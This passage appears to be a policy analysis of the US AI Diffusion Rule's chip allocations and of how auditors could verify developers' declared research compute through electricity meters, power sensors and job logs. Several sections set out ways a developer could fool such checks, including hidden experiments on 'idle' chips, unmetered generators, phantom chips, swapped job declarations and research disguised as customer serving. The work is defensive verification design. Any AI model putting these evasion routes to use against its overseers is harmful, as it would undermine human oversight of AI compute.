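Small orders did not count toward the country's allocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Ten companies that each bought the maximum exempt amount every year for three years would have imported 807 million TPP, more than the allocation. This was acceptable because the rule targeted large clusters, and ten separate companies would probably not pool their chips to train one model. The exception would have been a much bigger gap in a rule meant to limit research agents, which seldom need a large cluster.

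Measuring chips by TPP also favored running agents on new chips. By Epoch AI's inference index, 13,200 GB300s could do the agent work of about 330,000 H100s. The rule counted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with high computing power per unit of chip area. The H20 met neither condition, so it did not count, despite its fast memory.

### Universal and national validated end users

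Companies that wanted to build large data centers in middle countries could apply to become validated end users. Approved companies received their own allocations and no longer needed a license for each order, in exchange for accepting security rules and inspections.

*Universal* status was for companies from favored countries and let them build anywhere outside the restricted group. Its limits were shares of all the advanced AI computing power that the corporate group owned, measured in TPP:

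- at most 25% could be outside the favored countries;
- at most 7% could be in any single country outside them;
- if the company was American, at most 50% could be outside the United States.

*National* status was also open to companies from middle countries, but they needed a separate authorization for each country in which they operated. Its limits were fixed amounts that grew every quarter until 2027:

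| Limit per company and country | Million TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS based these figures on its estimates of the clusters developers would need for the largest training runs. It set the limits about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the frontier.

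The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that validated companies' chips did not count against the country's allocation. The limit of 49,900 H100s therefore applied only to buyers without validated status, not to the country as a whole.

Validated companies had to report twice a year how many chips of each type they had bought, moved and installed at each facility, and how many they had lost to damage, failure or resale. They also had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect the records and their data centers. National applicants had to list their customers and explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring signal delays to nearby servers. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to each company's security every year, but the rule did not require an assessor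 to check the chip count.

### One company's allocation

Suppose the example developer is American, owns all its chips and has universal status. It draws up the following plan for its 996,000 H100-equivalents:

| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | H100-equivalents | Share | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 520,000 | 52.2% | At least 498,000 (50%) |
| Other favored countries | 240,000 | 24.1% | None of their own |
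| Middle country A | 100,000 | 10.0% | At most 69,700 (7%) |
| Middle country B | 80,000 | 8.0% | At most 69,700 (7%) |
| Middle country C | 56,000 | 5.6% | At most 69,700 (7%) |
| All middle countries | 236,000 | 23.7% | At most 249,000 (25%) |

The plan meets the 50% and 25% limits but exceeds the 7% limit in countries A and B. The developer has to move 40,600 H100-equivalents out of those two countries. Country C has room for 13,700 of them, and the other 26,900 could go to a fourth middle country or to a favored one. A company that wants to use its full 25% needs at least four middle countries, because three can hold only 21%.

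The developer could instead keep all 100,000 H100-equivalents in country A by adding about 433,000 elsewhere, which would bring its fleet to 1.43 million and country A's share down to 7%. At least 194,000 of the added H100-equivalents would have to be in the United States to keep 50% of the fleet there, so the rule rewarded companies for building domestically.

A company with national status could have held 270,000 H100-equivalents in country A by the end of 2026, almost four times the example developer's 69,700. Adding the developer's chips and the country's own allocation brings the total to about 390,000, nearly eight times the allocation alone.

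For developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, these shares would have applied mainly to the companies they rent from. The rule assigned chips to their owner, and if a different company operated them, that company needed its own validated status. A compute declaration assigns hours to whoever decides which jobs run, so the rule and the declaration could attribute the same cluster to different companies.

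### Chips without hours or purposes

A chip counted the same against an allocation whether it sat idle, served customers or ran research agents around the clock. BIS asked for the number of chips and their location, but not how many hours they ran. It would have learned who used a data center from the customer lists of national validated end users, but not how much of it each customer used or for what.

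The rule did restrict one use, the training of large models. Without BIS's permission, a validated end user could not train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in a middle country, or rent out chips to a company from such a country for that purpose. It could still fine-tune such a model there with up to 25% of the original training operations. The rule explicitly left inference unrestricted, both on rented chips and through APIs. It set no limit on *internal research inference*, and it limited *research compute* only where a single training run crossed the threshold.

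A limit on where chips are located is also a poor guide to who uses them. A company in a middle country that had used up its allocation could rent 50,000 H100s in Virginia and run research agents on them remotely. Those chips would count only toward their owner's American share. The country's installed base would stay at 790 million TPP while its companies used twice that much computing power.

BIS knew that people could use American models and chips from abroad and presented this as an advantage. It wanted to control the location of the largest clusters and of the most advanced models' weights, and remote access let other countries benefit from both without receiving them. Omitting remote access was reasonable for that aim, but it would be a serious defect in a budget on research, because a company can move its research to a rented cluster abroad much faster than it can move chips.

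### The case for the rule

BIS argued that advanced AI could help people develop biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It thought restricting sales to China alone was not enough because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover. The weights of a finished model are even harder to contain, since a thief can instantly copy them anywhere.

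A worldwide ban would also have had serious drawbacks. BIS expected foreign companies to find uses for AI in medicine, education and climate research that American firms would miss. It also thought American developers might need clusters abroad to stay ahead. It therefore tried to limit the largest clusters without restricting most of the chip trade. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented universal status as a way for trusted companies to expand quickly while keeping frontier training at home.

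How well the amounts fit this purpose can be estimated with the earlier assumptions for a training run, in which H100s work with 16-bit numbers at half their peak speed:

| Illustrative arithmetic | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One year's small orders | 1,700 | 3.8 years |
| A middle country's allocation | 49,900 | 47 days |
| A national validated end user in 2027 | 320,000 | 7 days |

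The size limit on the small-order exception was an effective barrier, since nobody would spend the almost four years needed to reach the threshold on one training run. A country's allocation was a much weaker barrier. BIS intended it to allow any model short of the frontier, but a single owner that bought the whole allocation could have reached the threshold in under seven weeks. To prevent training at that scale, BIS would have had to rely on its legal restrictions rather than on a shortage of chips.

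### Objections from industry and other countries

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as it appeared, calling it misguided and warning that it would squander America's technological lead. Chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against it for months. According to the news site TechRound, firms warned that tight limits would push customers toward Chinese suppliers while bureaucracy delayed American chips.

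That warning applies best to medium-sized buyers. A company that wanted 1,000 H100s could use the exception for small orders, and one that wanted 100,000 could justify the cost of becoming a validated end user. A company that wanted 5,000 had to apply for a license and hope that others had not already used up the country's allocation, which a single data center with 22,000 B200s would have exhausted. How many of these buyers would have turned to Chinese chips depends on how many were for sale and how good they were, which the objection does not address.

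Governments objected to how the rule grouped countries. On the day the US government announced it, two European commissioners publicly complained that only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the favored list, although companies trade freely across all 27. Giving India the same allocation as Malta was also hard to defend. A regulator that gave every AI company the same number of chip-hours for research would face a similar complaint.

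The Trump administration adopted several of these arguments. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". According to the research company Kharon, BIS also said the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The rule was complex because it combined fixed allocations, rising allocations and shares of a fleet, and the same data center could fall under any of them depending on its owner.

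### Withdrawal without repeal

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that its staff should not enforce it in the meantime. A formal notice was to follow (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The notice had not appeared by June, when a Semiconductor Industry Association representative told Export Compliance Daily that the gap was creating "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty" (*State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025). Officials had told some companies that they could still use the new exceptions created by the rule, even though BIS planned to rescind it.

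The administration moved to narrower controls focused on China. With the announcement, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train AI models, and on ways to detect illegal resale. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The resulting regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced near-automatic refusal with a case-by-case review for chips below certain limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. It also caps the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at 50% of the TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States.

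If Nvidia had shipped a hypothetical 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so those chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the Diffusion Rule had allocated to Poland for three years. The comparison is inexact, because Polish companies could also have obtained chips through validated status and BIS can still refuse any Chinese application, but it shows how far US policy had moved from the earlier allocations.

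The 2026 regulation covers remote access in more detail. Applicants must name any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places who would rent the exported chips, and describe how the data center will keep out military users and other prohibited customers. BIS would therefore learn who intends to use the chips, but still not for how many hours. The November 2026 license rule for overseas data centers goes further by setting a numerical threshold, 12 million TPP, for remote access by Chinese companies.

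BIS was slower to produce a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded that the press release announcing non-enforcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury inferred that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

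The rule's text remained in the federal regulations. eCFR's *Regional stability*, part of the government's online code of regulations, still included the allocation of 790 million TPP on 8 June 2026, and CustomsMobile, a site that republishes the code, still showed the 25% and 7% limits on 26 August. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS planned to formally repeal the rule by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September.

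### What a research budget could borrow

The schedule for national validated end users is a model for limiting research compute that falls between a share cap and a fixed cap. BIS published limits that would rise over three years, so companies could plan ahead while the regulator set the rate of growth.

Suppose the example developer may use 150,000 H100-equivalents for research, and the regulator raises this limit 2.7-fold over a year, as BIS did for national validated end users between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. The new limit is 405,000. If the developer's fleet grows fourfold in the same year, the limit falls from 15% of the fleet to about 10%.

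A regulator could also copy how BIS treated corporate groups. The small-order limit applied to the ultimate parent and the universal shares covered every subsidiary, so a company could not avoid them by changing which subsidiary owned the chips. The inventories by facility, which listed losses separately, are close to what an auditor needs to establish how many chip-hours were available.

Companies accepted inspections for validated status because it gave them larger allocations. A larger research allowance could similarly persuade developers to open their job logs to an auditor instead of submitting only totals. The auditor's error would then matter less, because the companies with the most research compute would also reveal the most about it.

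The nested shares would be easy to rewrite to limit how compute is used instead of where it is located. With the same percentages, the example developer could use up to 249,000 H100-equivalents for research, including at most 69,700 for internal research inference. Enforcing such shares would be much harder, because an inspector can see which country a rack is in but not whether it is running research.

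Reports twice a year would also be too infrequent for a research budget. BIS measured the American 50% share on the reporting dates, which is sensible for chips that take weeks to ship and install. Research jobs can move to other chips within minutes, so a company could switch to serving customers on the reporting date and resume research the next morning. A research budget therefore has to count the computing used throughout the period between reports.

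The rule shows the risk of relying on an agency regulation alone. The agency stopped enforcing it with a press release, and more than a year later the limits were still in federal regulations while companies ignored them. If the same thing happened to a published cap on research compute, developers that had reorganised their research to comply would fall behind those that had correctly guessed that nobody would check.

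## Checking declared use against electricity consumption

The job logs behind a declaration come from the developer, and an auditor can examine only a sample of them. Electricity records provide a separate check, because the utility that supplies the site meters its total consumption for billing. An AI server that is training a large model draws about four times as much power as an idle one. If a company declares that thousands of chips stood idle, its electricity bill should be lower than if they had been training models.

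Electricity meter readings can be used to check only the total in a declaration, not the share that went to *research compute* or to *internal research inference*, which is part of research compute.

### The expected energy

The auditor first calculates how much electricity the declared chips should have used:

**expected energy = PUE × sum over chip types of (number of chips × rated power per chip × load × hours)**

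The rated power per chip includes the chip's share of the power for its server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. Load is the average power draw as a share of the rated power. It differs from the share of hours in which a chip has a job, because a chip can have a job all day and still draw well under its maximum. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) then accounts for the electricity used in cooling and power conversion.

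Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for its DGX server with eight H100s, and Nvidia gives 14.3 kW for the version with eight B200s. For the example developer, the calculation is as follows, with an assumed PUE of 1.2 and an assumed load of 80%:

| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | H100 | B200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 350,000 | 550,000 |
| Rated power per chip, with server share | 1.275 kW | 1.788 kW | |
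| Equipment at rated power | 255 MW | 626 MW | 881 MW |
| With a PUE of 1.2 | 306 MW | 751 MW | 1,057 MW |
| Energy in two weeks at 80% load | 82 GWh | 202 GWh | 284 GWh |

The result depends heavily on the load. At a load of 70% instead of 80%, the same fleet would use 249 GWh, 35 GWh less. An auditor who assumed rated power would expect 355 GWh and might conclude that a busy fleet was partly idle.

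### How much power different work draws

The best measurements of training come from Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*. They combined readings from a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with records from a cloud company that had run benchmark training jobs on up to 64 servers. All the servers had eight H100s and the same 10.2 kW rating. The data contain about 117,000 power readings from nine jobs, including these:

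| Work | Average power per server | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 13-billion-weight language model on 1 server | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| Training a 175-billion-weight language model on 64 servers | 7.67 kW | 75% |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight language model on 64 servers | 5.91 kW | 58% |
| Training an image classifier in large batches on 1 server | 5.76 kW | 56% |
| Training an image classifier in small batches on 1 server | 4.60 kW | 45% |
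| Idle | 1.8 kW | 18% |

Even a stress test of all the processors drew only 8.4 kW, or 82%. The 80% in the example is therefore high for a fleet that mostly trains models. The small-batch job drew little power because its chips spent much of their time waiting for data. Researchers' experiments may often draw little power for the same reason, since developers optimise short test runs less carefully than runs that last months.

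Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula for predicting the power of a training job:

**average power = idle power + extra power × log(x) / (5.11 + log(x))**

Here *x* is the number of operations each server performs in one step of training, which an auditor can calculate from the job's settings. As *x* grows, power rises quickly at first and then levels off. With separate constants for language models and image classifiers, the predictions were off by about 11% on average. Assuming that servers draw their rated power gave errors of 27% to 37%.

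For inference, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of H100 servers at a US national laboratory ten times per second. Each server had four H100s, and its GPUs and CPUs were rated at 3,520 watts combined. They drew 420 watts when idle and about 2,800 when serving a 70-billion-parameter model to a steady stream of users. Power hardly rose beyond about 25 requests per second, but in a related test the server's output kept growing at much higher request rates. A meter can therefore show that such a server is busy, but not how much text it produces.

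Inference also has two stages, processing the prompt and generating the answer, which draw different amounts of power. In *The xPU-athalon* (2026), Nvidia's chips used about 50% to 60% as much power for generation as for prompt processing. The ratio was 75% on chips from SambaNova and 100% on those from Cerebras, which drew 80% of their rated power even when idle. It would be very hard to tell from the electricity bill how long such chips sat idle.

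A chip's power draw also depends on how many requests it handles at once. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of 300 watts for an H100 handling one request and 600 watts for one handling 128. It found no published measurements for the B200 as of March 2026, so it scaled up the H100's figures and put the uncertainty at 20%. The lack of measurements is a serious gap for the example developer, whose B200s account for 71% of its rated power.

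### Would the meter reveal that the idle chips were busy?

Suppose the example developer declares 7% of its chips idle for the whole two weeks but secretly runs experiments on them. For simplicity, assume that the 7% applies to each type of chip, that busy chips run at 80% load, and that idle chips draw the 18% that Newkirk and colleagues measured.

| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | Energy in two weeks |
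|---|---|
| Expected from the declaration: 93% of chips busy, 7% idle | 269 GWh |
| Actual: all chips busy | 284 GWh |
| Difference | 15.5 GWh, or 5.8% |

The difference is smaller than 7% because idle chips still use some electricity. If the developer had declared the chips broken and switched off, the auditor would expect them to use no electricity, and the difference would grow to 20 GWh, or 7.5%.

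A simulation by Vercellino and colleagues gives a similar result. They scaled their measurements up to a year of training and fine-tuning at a site with 10 MW of equipment. Average power rose by about 0.06 MW for each additional percentage point of servers in use. Going from 80% to 87% of servers in use would raise it from 5.9 to 6.3 MW, an increase of 7%.

Whether an auditor would notice 15.5 GWh depends on how accurately it can predict the 269 GWh. An auditor outside the site has to allow for the following errors:

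- **Load.** The 11% error for H100s and the 20% for B200s are the best published figures. They cover differences between kinds of work as well as errors in the power estimates.
- **Equipment outside the servers.** Nvidia's ratings leave out network switches and separate storage. Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts for an H100 and its surrounding equipment is 14% higher than the 1,275 watts used here, so the auditor might add 7% and allow an error of 7% either way.
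- **Weather and cooling.** Cooling takes more electricity on hot days. If the PUE varied between 1.15 in winter and 1.25 in summer (an assumption), using the average of 1.2 would cause an error of up to 4%, or 11 GWh.
- **The meter.** An error of 0.5% is assumed here.

Independent errors partly cancel, so the auditor combines them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. The errors for H100s and B200s count in proportion to their shares of the power, 29% and 71%:

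**√((0.29 × 11)² + (0.71 × 20)² + 7² + 4² + 0.5²) ≈ 17%**

| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | Error using published figures | Error after measurements at the site |
|---|---|---|
| H100 load | 11% | 4% (assumed) |
| B200 load | 20% | 4% (assumed) |
| Equipment outside the servers | 7% | None, with its own meter |
| PUE | 4% (assumed) | None, with meters on the servers' supply |
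| Meter | 0.5% (assumed) | 0.5% (assumed) |
| Combined | 17%, or 45 GWh | 3%, or 8 GWh |

An auditor using only published figures would miss the hidden experiments. The 15.5 GWh difference is only about a third of the expected error, and an honest developer could produce the same difference by running slightly more demanding jobs than the auditor assumed.

The second column describes an auditor who may install meters inside the site and measure a sample of the developer's own jobs. The energy used by the hidden experiments would then be almost twice the expected error. That would justify asking questions, though choosing an alarm level also requires deciding how many false alarms to accept. The 3% is optimistic because the developer's mix of jobs changes every week. The chips' built-in power sensors can't replace the meters, because they are accurate only to about 5% and report through software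 that the developer controls.

A developer could shrink this difference by running the hidden chips slowly. If each chip ran one agent at a time and drew 43% of its rated power, the ratio for an H100 handling a single request, the extra energy would fall to about 6 GWh, or 2.3%. Even the better-equipped auditor would probably miss that. However, each hidden chip would then produce only a small fraction of the text it could.

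### Batteries and generators

The error calculation should exclude batteries and generators, because a developer could use them deliberately to conceal computing. Batteries are a minor problem over two weeks. A battery that can deliver 100 MW for four hours holds 0.4 GWh, or 0.15% of the expected energy, and the site has to recharge it through the same meter. In hourly readings, however, the same battery could conceal 100 MW of computing for four hours.

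An unmetered generator poses a far greater risk to this check. To supply the missing 15.5 GWh, it would need to deliver only 46 MW around the clock, and large data centers usually have backup generators. The utility's bill would then match the declaration almost perfectly. The auditor has to put a meter on every generator, or at least compare fuel deliveries with the hours the developer says the generators ran.

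Cooling can also mislead an honest auditor. Newkirk and colleagues point out that the servers' built-in fans count as computing equipment, whereas the building's cooling system counts toward the PUE. If a company replaces air-cooled servers with liquid-cooled ones, power may move from one category to the other even though the work stays the same. Heat also affects the chips. Meta noticed that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

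### What a matching bill can establish

The energy that reached a site limits how much work its chips can have done. When the electricity bill matches the declaration, the auditor can calculate how many additional chips could have been running within the margin of error. The 3% error leaves room for about 14,000 B200s at 80% load, equivalent to 32,000 H100s. The 17% error leaves room for about 78,000 B200s, or 176,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a 15% cap would allow the example developer for all its research compute. A match based on published figures would therefore be nearly useless for enforcing such a cap.

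The check is much more sensitive when a site's chips are supposed to be idle or off. If the developer had agreed to leave its fleet idle for two weeks, the auditor would expect 63 GWh. Secretly running 7% of the chips would still add 15.5 GWh, a 25% increase. If the developer had agreed to switch the fleet off, any large reading would be suspicious. Electricity readings are therefore better for verifying a pause than for verifying a limit on research while the remaining chips serve customers.

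Electricity metering can also reveal when a developer declares chips it doesn't have to loosen a percentage cap. Declaring 50,000 nonexistent B200s would raise expected energy use by 29 GWh, or 11%, without raising metered consumption. The developer could close the gap by wasting electricity, for example by running pointless calculations on its real chips, but only if those chips were not already running close to their maximum power.

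Meter readings aren't enough to establish whose work the chips did. In the measurements above, large training jobs drew about 75% of rated power, and a busy inference server drew about 80% of a slightly different rating. That difference is too small to distinguish training from inference at a site that does both, and relabelling research as customer serving doesn't change the energy total.

The auditor also cannot learn anything about a site from another site's meter. In the earlier example, the developer left 50,000 H100-equivalents out of its count. If those were 22,000 B200s in a building the auditor already monitored, they would add about 13 GWh, or 4.7%, to the bill, which an auditor with a 3% error might notice. The same chips in an undeclared building would not affect that bill.

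### The pattern of power over time

Power readings taken every second contain more information than a two-week total. During training, many chips calculate together and then pause together while they exchange results. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, total power swung between 12 and 48 kW. Power use from customer inference varies with the time of day instead. They also simulated an inference site using traffic data from Microsoft's cloud, and demand rose after 9 in the morning and fell after 10 at night.

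These patterns are easier to recognise when a developer has no reason to disguise them. The daily cycle also faded in the simulation when the site was busy most of the time, as a company's chips usually are. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to classify work from power consumption alone if a state were trying to deceive inspectors. They think it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record the power pattern of jobs whose purpose they know.

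### RAND's proposal for power sensors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes a more thorough version of the electricity check. It is meant to catch even a state determined to hide a violation, as long as the violation takes thousands of chips for several months. Sensors inside the data center measure the power used by AI chips, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared jobs on a computing cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors then compare the total computing with the amount the confirmed jobs account for.

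The comparison is hard because power does not translate directly into arithmetic. In the earlier example, an H100 writing for a single user performed about 0.3% of the operations it could. If the same chip trained a model at half its peak speed and drew twice the power, it would do more than 80 times as much arithmetic per kilowatt-hour. Baker and colleagues therefore describe three ways to do the accounting:

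| Method | How inspectors estimate the total | How much the declared jobs explain |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Count the hours in which chips were active | The chip-hours the jobs would need if the developer ran them efficiently |
| Estimate operations | Calculate operations from power readings | The operations the jobs require, plus a fixed allowance for repeated work |
| Match patterns | Count the hours in which chips were active | The hours in which power and data traffic match a confirmed job |

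The training run from the section on units illustrates the first method. It required 10²⁵ operations and took 8.4 million H100-hours. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach about 50% of peak speed in training, counting only required operations. At that speed, the run should have taken 5.6 million H100-hours. The inspectors would accept that many hours and treat the other 2.8 million as unexplained, even though the developer had spent them on recomputation, hardware failures and waiting. Assuming higher efficiency would let a cheating developer hide less computing but would cause more false alarms. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by helping the developer run its jobs more efficiently.

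Under the second method, inspectors would ideally work out from the sensor readings that the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the rules allow a third more operations than the job requires, enough to recompute every intermediate result once. The inspectors would then accept 1.33 × 10²⁵ operations and ask about the rest, which here came from hardware failures. Inference is simpler, according to Baker and colleagues, because the performed and required operations are the same by default. An auditor would still need to allow for agents that process the same context repeatedly.

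Inspectors using this method also need to know the number of operations per unit of energy, which depends on the chip, its temperature, its clock speed and the kind of calculation. They may only be able to work out several possible totals, such as one if the chip was training a model and another if it was doing inference. The developer would then have to produce the results of a computation that matches one of these totals.

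A developer could exploit that freedom. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while a second server can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares A on the first and B on the second, which accounts for both servers' power use with 200 units of work. It actually swaps the jobs, completes 400 units, and hides half of them. Baker and colleagues would reject declarations that assign jobs to servers so inefficiently.

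The third method uses changes in power and data traffic over time, which a total doesn't show. Inspectors would run a declared job on similar chips, record these changes, and look for the same pattern in the data center. A developer might respond by running the job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern. Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether that is possible before anyone relies on the method.

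All three methods also fail if the declared work is padded. A developer could declare the same job twice, submit code with calculations it never ran, or claim to have run a large model on prompts whose answers it could predict with less computing power. Inspectors can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues think unused calculations hidden in code would be the hardest to find.

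### Where the sensors go, and what nobody has built yet

Inspectors could measure a whole data center's electricity consumption with a few ordinary meters, but they would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Measuring every chip separately might require the manufacturer to redesign servers so that a sensor fits between each chip and its power supply. As a compromise, inspectors could put a meter on each server's power supply. The example developer would need 68,750 of these meters, one for every eight chips.

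Inspectors also have to make sure that no power bypasses the sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras, containers that reveal tampering, and searches for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could also compare the sensor readings with the heat leaving the building and the size of its cooling system. To protect the developer's secrets, they would read the devices on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The developer could also open a random sample of devices to check for unauthorised functions.

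Power meters are ordinary products, but several other parts of the scheme did not exist when Baker and colleagues wrote:

- a reliable way to predict the best achievable efficiency and the power pattern of a given job on a given cluster;
- power sensors for this purpose, or evidence that existing ones are suitable;
- tamper-proof enclosures for the servers;
- tests that detect code or data designed to fool inspectors when they rerun part of a job;
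- small computing clusters that both sides trust.

Until engineers make substantial progress on these, Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the scheme. A national regulator has an easier task, because it can demand documents, question employees and punish false statements. It could start with the developer's job logs and meters on the servers' power supply, without waiting for tamper-proof hardware or a mutually trusted cluster.

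### What electricity data already exists

Utility bills are the most direct record of electricity use, but they are private and usually go to the data center's owner, so developers that rent their chips may never see them. A bill may cover several tenants in the same building, and its billing period may not match the two weeks that a declaration covers. The auditor would need the bills and more detailed meter readings from the cloud provider, and the developer's part of the building would need a separate meter.

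Governments are beginning to collect such data for other reasons, mainly to plan power grids. The European Union has required data centers to disclose their energy use since 2024, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, about 1,400 in total. At rated power, 1 MW supplies only about 560 B200s, so the survey would include almost any cluster that matters for a compute cap. It would take only about nine hours of staff time per site each year.

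But the survey would not help an auditor much in its proposed form. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a law that protects the confidentiality of individual answers. An annual total would also hide a violation that lasted a few weeks. If the example developer secretly used its idle chips for two weeks, the extra 15.5 GWh would be about 0.2% of its yearly consumption. EIA plans to run the survey in 2027, but the proposal does not settle whether companies must answer.

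In March, EIA launched voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centers (EIA, 2026). In a letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA's administrator called the pilots a necessary step toward a nationwide mandatory survey and said they cover on-site generation. An auditor would need that information too, since a utility bill doesn't include power from a site's own generators.

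A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), describes two measures. Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would have the EIA add computing sites to an existing form for utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report to a registry of large loads any customer that uses 50 MW or more. At rated power and a PUE of 1.2, a 50 MW site can hold about 23,000 B200s, or 53,000 H100-equivalents. The registry could help an auditor find large sites missing from a developer's list, but a developer could keep smaller clusters off the registry.

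National estimates of data center electricity use are no use for checking a declaration. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) cites a Harvard-led estimate of 82 TWh a year for 403 US data centers. At 80% load, the example developer alone would use 7.4 TWh a year. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) use equipment shipments and models of each device's power use to estimate that all US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. Checking a chip count against such an estimate would be circular, because the estimate starts from a count of equipment.

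Satellite images let an auditor check a site without relying on anyone's report. Analysts identify data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, and permits and company documents can confirm the details. The size of the cooling system indicates the most power a site could use, which helps the auditor spot a building far too large for the chips declared there. The auditor still needs the meter readings, because ordinary images do not show how hard the chips worked during a particular two weeks.

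## When chips declared for customers do research instead

Electricity records can't reveal research that a developer has declared as serving customers. A cap on *research compute* makes it easier to hide research this way, because serving customers is then likely to be the largest item in the declaration.

### Why the same chip can do both

To serve a model, a developer loads its weights into the memory of a group of chips and starts a program that accepts requests and processes many of them at once. Research agents send their requests to the same kind of program. If they use a model that is also on sale, the same chips can serve mostly customers at noon and mostly agents at midnight without any change in setup. The agents' requests carry a different API key, but a chip can process them in the same batch as customers' requests.

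If the agents need a different model, the developer has to swap the weights. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that makes this fast by keeping an idle model's weights in the server's ordinary memory. For one large model on eight chips, the system frees the chips in about one second and restores the model in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a start from scratch. While the model is idle, the chips can run batch jobs or reinforcement-learning rollouts, although Ant had not yet tested the rollout part from end to end.

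*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a customer model and a research model on the same chip. The researchers replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight Nvidia H800s, which used only 18.9% of the chips' computing capacity on average. The system uses the spare capacity for rollouts but gives priority to customers' requests when they arrive. It raised training throughput 1.3- to 3.3-fold over systems with a fixed set of chips, and customers' response times stayed within the agreed limits.

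Research is harder to count when it shares a chip with customers, because a chip-hour measures only how long the chip was allocated. If the log records only that the chip belonged to the customer cluster, the whole hour counts as customer serving, even if research rollouts did most of the computation. A better log would divide the hour between the two uses. When customers and research agents use the same model, the hour can reasonably be divided by tokens, so an hour in which agents generated 70% of the tokens would count as 0.7 hours of research. If they use different models, the developer would have to measure how long each model kept the chip busy.

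### What specialised chips and separate networks prevent

Some chips that are good at inference are poor at training. The H20, for example, has fast memory but slow arithmetic. A developer that served customers on H20s would gain little by training on them at night, but it could still run research agents on them. Such chips therefore limit the training part of research compute but hardly limit *internal research inference*.

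Slow networks have a similar effect. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data center into small groups of chips and throttling the connections between them, to make it uneconomic to train a model ten or more times the size of today's largest. Research agents that run separately could still work much as before.

Many companies keep their customer clusters in different data centers from their training clusters, but this distance is a weaker barrier to using customer chips for rollouts than it seems. The chips need new weights after every training step, and Gao and colleagues found that copying a model between clusters could take up to 145 seconds even over a fast link. But more than 95% of the weights stay the same from one step to the next, so they cut the transfer to less than 20 seconds over a much slower connection by sending only the changes.

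### Companies that have moved chips between research and customers

In a text from early 2025 that Atlas Cloud republished, DeepSeek said it used all its inference servers for customers during the day and moved some to research and training each night, when demand was low.

OpenAI moved chips the other way, from research to serving customers, in March 2025, when its new image generator attracted more users than the company could serve. Its president, Greg Brockman, later called these decisions "very painful," according to Gizmodo.

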